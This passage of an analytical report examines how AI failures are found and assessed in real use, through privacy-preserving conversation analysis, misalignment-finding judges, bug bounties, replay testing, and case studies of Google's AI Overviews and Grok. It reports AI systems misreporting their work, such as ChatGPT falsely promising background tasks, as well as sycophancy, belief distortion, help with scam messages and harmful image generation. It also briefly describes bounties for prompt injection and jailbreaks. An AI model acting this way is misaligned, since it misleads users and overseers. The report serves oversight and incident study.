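Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results. They failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that layered protections of this kind can fail. They recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. They argue that the Imperial audit does not rule out their attack, while Anthropic considers attacks of this type too impractical to be a serious risk.

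Google researchers built a tool with a mathematical guarantee instead. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the published result. If M is the method, and D and D′ are datasets that differ by one record, then for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that the result would have been almost as likely without that record. Urania adds random noise when it forms the groups and when it counts the keywords in each one. It then writes descriptions from the common keywords that remain. The guarantee therefore does not depend on a language model detecting every private detail.

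The patterns that this guarantee hides are mostly rare ones. Suppose each conversation contributes one keyword, ε is 1 and δ is one in a million. A standard rule adds noise to each keyword's count and publishes the keyword only if the noisy count exceeds 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε, or about 14. A keyword from 50 conversations will almost always be published, but one from three conversations has about a one in 135,000 chance, even if all three describe the same serious new failure.

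For common patterns, the loss from differential privacy may be small. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), in which Google applied Urania to image generation and editing, reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those of a version without the privacy guarantee. Combinations of attributes are harder to handle. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several differentially private methods, notes that most earlier work handles one attribute at a time. Staff who see separate counts for languages and tasks could miss a failure that affects only tax questions in Polish.

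Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each of its groups to make the groups less revealing. This will probably hide more of the rare failures from outside researchers. Anthropic's safety staff are less affected, because their searches do not use the minimum sizes or the final privacy check, and a few authorised people can trace a group back to individual accounts.

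### Asking why a user became unhappy

OpenAI has tried using people's reactions to find failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. The judges don't need to be told which failures to expect. They check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and they quote the evidence. Their findings are then grouped, much as in Clio, to reveal common problems.

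In one case, a user asked ambiguously for an Excel macro to delete certain data. Without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. A judge reading only the request and the code could easily have missed the problem, which the user's reply revealed.

In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work in the background. The user waited for hours and became frustrated before ChatGPT said it could not. OpenAI now tracks false promises of background work as a failure category. Ideally, newly discovered failures should end up being tracked in this way, though Sheahan does not report whether this method first brought the problem to OpenAI's attention.

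Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Searching these conversations is more efficient, but it could still leave most violations unread. If 5% of conversations showed a worsening mood, and violations were exactly twice as common in them as in the rest, they would contain (2 × 0.05) / (2 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 10%, of all violations. Sheahan gives neither the share of conversations with worsening mood nor the underlying violation rate, so the real proportion is unknown.

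Sheahan also tested how well different models did the judging. The judges scored each problem from 0, for no misalignment, to 7, for the most severe, and human experts supplied the reference labels. GPT-5's scores were closest to the experts', followed by those of OpenAI's older models o3 and o1. The ranking was the same for the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real problems found):

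F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of audit. The test set was deliberately built with a higher proportion of problems than ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the judges' flags will be wrong in normal use.

As a further check, the judges compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using only conversations. They found that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 was better at following instructions. These results match public feedback and OpenAI's own tests. This is encouraging evidence that the method can rediscover known differences, but it is harder to verify whether it finds most of the unknown ones.

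### When users like a harmful answer

A search that starts from unhappy users can miss harmful answers, because people may be pleased with them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that this happens. They studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with its own, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300.

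Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

When users seemed to have acted on Claude's answers and there were signs that Claude had distorted their value judgements or actions, the share of thumbs up fell below average, often because these users expressed regret. Some had sent messages Claude drafted and then felt the words were not their own. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average. In one group of about 50 cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and most continued to believe them.

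These findings are limited because a rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better answer. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, and a thumbs up is somewhat different from the change in mood that OpenAI's judges look for. Even so, the evidence suggests that a search based on dissatisfaction will tend to miss false beliefs that users are happy to hold.

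It can also miss harm to other people. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped a user write a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges examined the conversation only because the message expressed distress, which looked like the user's own. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch, and a scam message that expressed no distress might have escaped notice.

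The obvious remedy is to have a judge also read a random sample of conversations, including ones that ended happily. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried an open-ended version of this. They took 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public dataset, collected answers from 15 models made by four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each answer contained anything misaligned. The judge received no list of failures and did not rely on how users felt.

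For the 11 models in both rankings, the resulting ranking had a 0.973 correlation with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks, or that both methods mainly measure general quality. The judge was also an OpenAI model, so it might favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

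A judge can find a failure only if the sampled conversations give the model a chance to make it. In a separate test of how well WildChat predicts failure rates in real use, the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so an outside researcher who relies on it will learn little about how an agent behaves over hours of work.

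### Feedback buttons

Ratings are still useful, partly because they can give a company the text of the conversation as well as the user's verdict. When a user presses either rating button on Claude.ai, Anthropic receives the full conversation without the user's name and keeps it longer than an ordinary one. This access matters because privacy rules kept Anthropic's engineers from reading many of the unrated conversations they needed during the 2025 quality problems.

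Ratings are a poor way to measure how common a failure is. People tend to rate answers that were unusually good or bad, and what they choose to rate changes over time. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 involve a harmful pattern and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model eliminates the simple mistakes, those 400 ratings disappear and the harmful share rises from 5% to 8.3%, although there are still only 50 harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, and listed this effect among the possible explanations.

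### What bug bounties pay for

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The programme's rules sort reports before anyone investigates them, mostly by separating security flaws from unwanted content.

Google (2023) excluded possible copyright violations, problems it already knew about, and harmful uses that other tools already made possible. In October 2025 it launched a dedicated AI programme with rewards of up to $20,000 for security and abuse issues. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and alignment issues. Google still encourages researchers to report content problems, but does not think a reward programme is the right way to handle them.

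OpenAI's broader Safety Bug Bounty accepts some abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities, and staff from both the safety and security programmes review the reports. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* explains that the programme covers attacks in which an attacker's text takes control of an agent, if they work at least half the time. OpenAI excludes general breaches of its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. It may consider other flaws case by case if they create "direct paths to user harm" and have a specific fix.

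ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI periodically runs private programmes for particular types of harm, which cover some of the excluded jailbreaks. In its private biology programme, OpenAI has raised the reward for a universal jailbreak, one that gets a model to answer all of the programme's biosafety questions, from $25,000 to $50,000.

The table applies OpenAI's rules to some invented reports.

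| Report | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send a user's files to a stranger in six tries out of ten. | Eligible for the Safety Bug Bounty |
| The same attack works in one try out of ten. | Below the required success rate |
| A clever prompt makes ChatGPT swear. | Out of scope |
| One prompt defeats all of the biosafety questions. | Eligible for the private biology programme |
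| ChatGPT gives wrong advice about a common medicine whenever people ask in Portuguese. | Case by case, if there is a specific fix |

The other two companies also restrict which findings qualify. Microsoft's 2025 rules for its Copilot assistant excluded prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Anthropic, by contrast, offered up to $25,000 in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks that got past its protections against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

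Bounty programs have sensible reasons for keeping their rules narrow. They work best when engineers can reproduce a flaw, fix it and close the report. One bad answer doesn't show how often a model gives such answers, and paying for each example would reward people for repeating a prompt until the model failed.

But the bounty's rules are a poor guide to how much harm a flaw does. If 10,000 agents visit a page with an attack that works one time in ten, the attack will take control of about 1,000. The wrong medical advice involves no attacker and may need retraining instead of a specific fix, yet it could affect every Portuguese speaker who asks. A company that treats its bounty as its main channel for outside reports could easily overlook this kind of lasting weakness.

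### A shared system for reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider system in which researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form. The form would record details such as the system's version, what happened and which policy the behaviour breaks. This should make reports easier to reproduce and sort. Researchers would also follow agreed rules for testing systems responsibly.

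They also want developers to accept a much broader range of flaws than most bounties do, and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The promise matters because testing for a flaw can itself break a product's terms of use. They also call for shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected, because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a flaw in one model may affect many products built on it.

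This would help with the medical example, since a researcher could report it without first arguing that it was a security flaw. Reports would still need sorting, and a broader scope would bring in more trivial and duplicate ones. Even a well-documented flaw report doesn't show how many users have encountered the problem, so the developer would still have to search its own conversations to find out.

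### Conversations that nobody reads

That search will leave out many conversations. Sheahan's judges read only conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and METR's study of Claude Code drew only on users who had opted in. People who opt out may well do more sensitive work, so the AI failures they encounter could differ from everyone else's.

Excluding business customers leaves a larger gap. Anthropic left its business plans and API traffic out of the results in the 2024 Clio paper and out of the 2026 pilot. Its safety staff search some API traffic, but not the accounts of certain trusted customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. These exclusions protect confidential information, but they leave out many of the agents that companies build for their own use. A business that builds on someone else's model therefore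 has to search its own logs, with its customers' permission, and send what it finds to the model's developer.

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study a full year. If older conversations are gone, a company that discovers a failure may be unable to find out when it began. The studies also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person whose false belief grew over several weeks of chats.

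## Testing whether a failure is systemic or mainly reputational

A failure often comes to light through a single bad output. Suppose a customer of an online pharmacy asks its chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with naproxen, another anti-inflammatory painkiller. The chatbot says yes, even though the combination raises the risk of stomach bleeding. She posts a screenshot, and thousands of people share it. The pharmacy's staff need to know whether this was a rare error or a weakness that is misleading other customers.

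The first step is to check that the chatbot really gave this answer. The pharmacy can look for the conversation in its logs, if it still has them. In May 2024, people shared many screenshots of strange results from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. A Google blog post from that month, *AI Overviews*, said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about depression and smoking while pregnant.

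### Replaying the request

The staff then send the chatbot the same question many times and count how often the failure recurs. One repeat isn't enough, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. Microsoft, in a 2026 post on responding to AI incidents, contrasts this with ordinary software, where the same input reproduces the same fault and a single test can confirm a repair.

Suppose they replay the question 200 times and the chatbot gives the wrong answer 12 times, a failure rate of 6%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 3.5% to 10%. If customers ask 50,000 similar questions a week and the chatbot gets them wrong at the same rate, it gives about 3,000 wrong answers a week, with an interval of roughly 1,700 to 5,100.

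At a 6% failure rate, an engineer who tries the question ten times has a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of seeing only correct answers, so a quick check could easily miss the problem.

Even 200 correct answers would leave a lot of room for failures. To find the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably consistent with n clean replays, set the chance of seeing no failures to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so:

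p ≈ 3/n

After 200 clean replays, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/200, or 1.5%. That could mean as many as 750 wrong answers a week.

| Clean replays | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a week at 50,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 3,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 750 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 10 |

If staff can't reproduce a bad answer, they can therefore limit their estimate of how common the failure is, but they can't conclude that it was isolated. That limit holds only if the replay uses the same version of the model, the same system prompt, the earlier messages in the conversation and any documents that the chatbot looked up. Microsoft points out that AI products often keep few logs for privacy reasons, which makes these conditions harder to reconstruct. If someone has since corrected the page on naproxen, 200 clean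 replays show that the chatbot works now, but not how many customers it misled last week.

### Changing the wording, the language and the user

The estimate of 3,000 failures depends on the assumption that other questions fail as often as the reported one. They probably fail less often, since the staff chose the reported question because it had failed.

To test it, they could write ten versions of the question and replay each one 20 times. If they again get 12 failures in 200, spread evenly across the ten versions, the estimate of 3,000 holds. But if all 12 come from one version, that version fails 60% of the time and the others rarely or never. If only 1% of customers use that wording, the chatbot fails about 300 times a week (60% of 500). Where privacy rules allow it, a better method is to replay 200 different questions from the logs once each, since these reflect how customers write.

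Each language needs a separate test. If the chatbot gets 50,000 questions a week, 5% of them in Spanish, and answers 20% of the Spanish ones wrong, it gives 500 wrong answers a week that replaying English questions would not reveal.

The failure may also depend on the user, since a chatbot may remember earlier conversations and a company may be testing different settings on different groups of customers. Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, for example, affected some people repeatedly and others not at all. Before dismissing a complaint they can't reproduce, staff should test for the failure with the customer's own settings.

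### Finding the cause and the worst plausible case

The same wrong answer could come from a problem that affects one topic or many. The pharmacy's page on naproxen may omit the warning, which would put only questions about naproxen at risk. Or someone may have recently told the chatbot to sound more reassuring, which could weaken its warnings about every medicine.

The staff can tell these apart with an ablation, removing one component at a time and replaying the question. If they remove the instruction to be reassuring and failures fall from 12 in 200 to none in 200, the instruction almost certainly contributed. Smaller tests are much less reliable, since 20 replays have a 29% chance of showing no failures even if the removal made no difference. The staff may also find several contributing causes. Microsoft notes that bad behaviour can result from a combination of training data, later adjustments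 to the model, the user's context and retrieved documents, and advises teams not to stall while waiting for certainty.

The staff should also consider the worst plausible outcome. Microsoft gives the example that inaccurate medical information is more serious than a wrong trivia answer from the same model. Suppose one in ten customers follows the pharmacy chatbot's bad advice, and one in 1,000 of those has a serious bleed. With 3,000 wrong answers a week, that is about 16 serious bleeds a year. Both fractions are invented, and a real pharmacy would need a doctor's estimates, but even rough numbers are enough to distinguish this fault from one where a chatbot gets football scores wrong 3,000 times a week.

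Finally, the staff should check whether the same failure has happened before. If it returned after a fix, the fix probably dealt with one example and left the cause in place. A new fault can produce the same symptom, though, so they need to trace the cause again.

### Four combinations and their costs

Whether a failure gets publicity is separate from whether it persists, so there are four combinations. A failure is loud if many people outside the organisation hear about it, and quiet otherwise.

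| Failure | Example | Cost of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Loud and systemic | The painkiller answer goes viral, and 6% of similar questions fail. | If the pharmacy calls it isolated, it apologises for one answer while thousands more follow. |
| Loud and isolated | The chatbot insults one customer after an hour of goading, and nobody can reproduce it. | If the pharmacy calls it systemic, engineers spend weeks on it and may add filters that block useful answers. |
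| Quiet and systemic | The chatbot gives slightly high doses for children, and no parent notices. | If the pharmacy calls it isolated, the harm can continue for months. |
| Quiet and isolated | One customer gets a garbled reply and asks again. | If the pharmacy calls it systemic, it wastes some staff time. |

Overlooking a systemic fault can cost far more than investigating a failure. If an investigation costs C and overlooking a systemic fault costs L, it is worth investigating whenever the probability that the fault is systemic exceeds C/L. For an investigation that costs £10,000 and a missed fault that would cost £1 million, the threshold is 1%. A dangerous failure is therefore worth investigating even when it is probably a fluke, but a garbled greeting may not be. A failure is best labelled "unresolved" until the tests are done.

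### Google's AI Overviews

Google announced the general US release of AI Overviews in May 2024. Within a couple of weeks, people were sharing summaries that recommended eating rocks and gluing cheese to pizza. Google had tested the feature before launch with deliberate attacks, samples of typical searches and a share of live traffic.

As part of its explanation, Google said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that some of the new searches seemed designed to produce mistakes. It also said it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in seven million unique queries that produced an overview.

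That rate is low, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Google counted overviews that were harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies, so an overview with the wrong opening date for a museum would not count. The rate also covers only violations that Google found, and it counts unique queries, so an answer that a million people saw might count once.

The causes Google listed were much broader than the jokes suggested:

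- On some subjects there was a "data void", meaning very little good material online. A satirical article about eating rocks had been one of the few pages on the question, and a geological software company had republished it.
- The system sometimes treated sarcastic forum posts as advice, as with the glue.
- In a small number of cases, it misread the language on a web page.

All of these causes could affect other searches, so Google made more than a dozen changes intended to help whole groups of queries, such as limiting satire and relying less on user-written posts where they could mislead. By Google's own account, the rock answer was an embarrassing example of a systemic vulnerability. Few people were likely to eat rocks, but the same weakness could produce mistakes that are easier to believe.

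Data voids remain a problem. In a 2026 New York Times investigation, republished by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the BBC podcaster Thomas Germain described inventing a hot-dog-eating championship in a blog post and ranking himself first. A day later, Google's answer listed him as the leading hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google replied that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do", essentially the same point it made about rocks in 2024. That is fair for this search but less reassuring for rare searches in general, because there are many of them and anyone can fill a gap with a false page.

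The most recent accuracy figures come from Oumi, an AI company that tested 4,326 searches at the newspaper's request. It used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose linked sources did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. In the later test, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported.

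Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi answered that Gemini models' scores on a version Google has checked are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. This addresses the errors but not the complaint about typical searches, because the checked version contains a selection of the same questions. Oumi's method also has weaknesses. Oumi used AI judges for the grading, and the hand check that it describes for its support judge covered only 25 accurate overviews, too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent. Oumi also sells tools for building this kind of judge.

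The newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is much weaker than the accuracy test. Google handles over five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions. As in the pharmacy example, the failure rate comes from one group of questions and the exposure from another, but here the scale is much larger. The real number of errors is probably very large, but nobody outside Google can calculate it from these data.

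### Grok's run of incidents

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so its failures are unusually visible. The table lists five incidents and the explanations that followed.

| Date | What Grok did | Explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ignored sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee had changed the prompt | Reversed the change |
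| May 2025 | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | An unauthorised prompt change had bypassed review | Published prompts and promised more checks |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments | A code update had brought back old instructions | Removed the old code and reworked the system |
| November 2025 | Ranked Musk above famous athletes and actors | Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" | Deleted some posts |
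| Winter 2025–26 | Edited photos to undress real people, including children | A post by Grok cited "lapses in safeguards" | Restricted image editing |

Czopek (2025) describes the earlier cases in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* In February, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the instruction about Musk and Trump because they thought it would help, and that the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

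In May, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes by discussing South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said somebody had evaded its review process for prompt changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that the company promised a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automatic systems missed. xAI also blamed the same change when Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. If xAI is right, a single edit affected Grok's answers on at least two different subjects.

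xAI gave its fullest explanation after the July incident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed up for 16 hours. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, then used ablations to find the responsible lines. One told Grok not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. Together they led Grok to repeat and reinforce extremist posts.

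Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but this is at best a partial explanation, since some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting. Czopek also notes that over the preceding weekend xAI had added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The old code may have made the problem much worse, but xAI had been steering Grok in that direction on purpose.

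Musk's explanation that adversarial prompting caused the November incident doesn't fit the evidence well. Users tested Grok with many comparisons, and eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* describes Grok preferring Musk to LeBron James for fitness, Mike Tyson in a fight and Tom Cruise as a film star. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that many of the questions were straightforward. A failure that persists across so many different prompts is systemic, although the direct harm was probably small and most of the damage was to Grok's credibility.

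In a more serious case the same month, PBS reported that France was taking action over French-language posts in which Grok questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. Six months earlier, Grok had expressed doubts about the Holocaust, which xAI blamed on the May prompt change. The recurrence in another language makes that explanation look incomplete, though it doesn't prove that the cause was the same.

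### The Grok image failures and the retest

At the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it posted the results publicly. Three analyses measured how common the sexualised images were:

- The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains that the Center scaled this 65% up to about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok had made, over a slightly longer period of 11 days.
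- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 41% and 65%, since the newspaper counted only images of women while the Center also counted men and children. Sampling error in the Center's figure is under one percentage point, which is too small to account for the gap. Even at the lowest estimate, Grok was posting about 200,000 such images a day, enough to rule out an isolated error without a careful test.

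*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, about 0.5% of the 4.6 million total. Because the most serious harm was such a small share, the worst plausible case needs its own count.

It is hard to tell how xAI itself explained the failure. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* took the phrase "lapses in safeguards" from a post that Grok wrote in reply to a user. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) notes that Grok also wrote a widely reported apology at a user's request, while the company said nothing for days. A chatbot will readily apologize or name a cause whether or not it has any information about what happened, so neither post is good evidence.

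On 14 January 2026, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, and had blocked such images where they were illegal, DW reported. Reuters tested the change, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries the results. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other, often saying that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request.

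The drop from 82% to 67% may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from a rise of about 3 percentage points to a fall of about 32. The reporters may also have used different prompts in the two rounds. The later figure still shows that the restrictions had not removed the underlying weakness. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that xAI had described the problem as an "isolated" lapse. Grok's public account on X was producing fewer sexualized images, but the chatbot would still make them when asked.

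More offensive text followed in March 2026, when Grok falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died. An X executive told British MPs that the posts were unacceptable and that the company was working on "robust guardrails", according to Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026). The British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation into X over the images in January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that by October Ofcom was still considering whether X had broken the law.

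### Do the one-off causes share a weakness?

In the incidents of February, May and July 2025, instructions to Grok reached the public before anyone at xAI had caught their effects. The stated causes were, in order, a misguided employee, an evaded review and a faulty software update. xAI would probably have caught all three problems if it had technically blocked every new instruction from going live until staff had tested the complete system on a set of ordinary and provocative posts. February gave xAI a clear warning that one person could change Grok's behaviour for everyone, but the review it had in place in May evidently did not block untested instructions, since somebody evaded it.

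By a rough calculation, three unrelated accidents in six months would also be unlikely. If a well-run company let a serious fault of this kind through once every two years on average, the expected number in six months would be 0.25, and by the Poisson formula the chance of three or more would be about 0.2%. That rate is invented, but even at one a year the chance is only about 1.4%.

The case is not conclusive. xAI hasn't published how many prompt changes it made without trouble, so nobody can compare its failure rate with another company's. Grok also answers in public, while a similar fault in a private chatbot might never reach the press. If no recent change caused the later incidents, as the explanations suggest, better control over changes would have done little to prevent them.

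Vergnolle cites reports of internal documents, according to which Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok. She argues more broadly that the company removed safeguards or never built them because it wanted speed, edginess and market value. Her evidence on staffing is second-hand, and her argument about motives is harder to prove than the gaps in the reports. Still, a very small safety team would help to explain both the careless prompt changes and the missing image safeguards. The evidence for a lasting weakness in how xAI tested and supervised Grok is strong, and much stronger than the evidence that poor change control alone was responsible.

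### How much attention to give to publicity

Public anger can reveal a problem that no metric covers. Users found Grok's hidden instruction about Musk and Trump. Claude users noticed declines that Anthropic's evaluations had missed, and ChatGPT users noticed GPT-4o's excessive flattery in April 2025. Microsoft warns that companies without suitable monitoring may learn of incidents from social media or complaints, later than they would like.

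Reputational damage can also hurt users. Microsoft argues that the main threat from an AI incident is loss of trust. If the pharmacy's customers stop believing its chatbot after one viral mistake, some may ignore its correct warnings.

Publicity is a poor measure of harm. A screenshot with two million views records only one failure, and people share answers because they are funny or shocking. People who held the false beliefs that Sharma and colleagues studied in Claude conversations complained little about them. If a pharmacy's engineers spend a month on a chatbot's rude reply that nobody can reproduce, an error in its doses for children goes uncorrected for another month.

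Publicity can also lead a company to fix only the most visible part of a problem. X's restrictions reduced the images on Grok's public account, but people could still make them in the chatbot. A company makes a similar mistake on a smaller scale when it blocks only the exact question in a viral screenshot. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs useful in an emergency but a losing strategy over time, because attackers adapt.

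It therefore seems sensible to let publicity affect how soon staff investigate, but not what they conclude. The pharmacy could replay every widely shared complaint 200 times within a day, and do the same each week for ten randomly chosen complaints that nobody shared. The random sample would give staff some chance of finding a fault like the one in the children's doses, provided that at least one parent had complained.

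## Separating rising harm from rising use and rising attention

Replaying a bad answer can show whether one product has a lasting weakness. Regulators, and companies with many products, also want to know whether a type of harm is becoming more common. The obvious way to find out is to count incidents each year, but such a count mixes three things:

reported incidents = harm per exposure × exposure × share of harmful events that someone reports

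Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has one million conversations in a year, 0.1% of them cause harm, and customers report 2% of the harmful ones. The result is 1,000 harmful conversations and 20 reports. The next year, exposure doubles to two million conversations and the harmful share falls to 0.075%, but customers report 4% of the harmful conversations because they have read about the problem in a newspaper. The result is 1,500 harmful conversations and 60 reports. Reports have tripled and total harm has grown by half, although the risk per conversation has fallen by a quarter.

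### How incidents get into the public databases

Two of the best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely mainly on news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each one works. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which of them describe an incident. In 2026 it held 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so the reading habits of a small group strongly affect the record.

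The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Its software groups related articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit reported months after a death can create a second entry. General articles about a danger also end up among the incidents. The higher total therefore doesn't mean that the OECD found six times as many events.

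Before either database records a harmful event, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with AI, keep a record and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the events that reached each of these six stages got through, the database would hold one event in 64. Sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who complain in public is more likely to get through. If a credit-scoring model quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, the databases will probably never include it.

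Reports also differ depending on who makes them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of chatbot-related problems, 95 from the users themselves and 90 from other people. Loss of insight, in which people do not recognise that they are unwell, appears in 22% of the users' own accounts and 60% of the others. A system that accepted only first-hand reports would miss many of these cases. Delusions appear in 55% of all the accounts, but this is a share of reported problems, so it cannot be used to estimate how many chatbot users develop delusions.

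### A method for estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method borrowed from epidemiology, where researchers also work with incomplete reports. An analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts, abbreviated SORT. The table shows the parts of their question about chatbots and self-harm.

| Part | Meaning | Self-harm question |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
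| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages the thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | One calendar year |

The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure in two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash records.
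- Tier 2 combines several partial sources into an estimate.
- Tier 3 is a plausible range from experts.
- Tier 4 is abstention, for cases where the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

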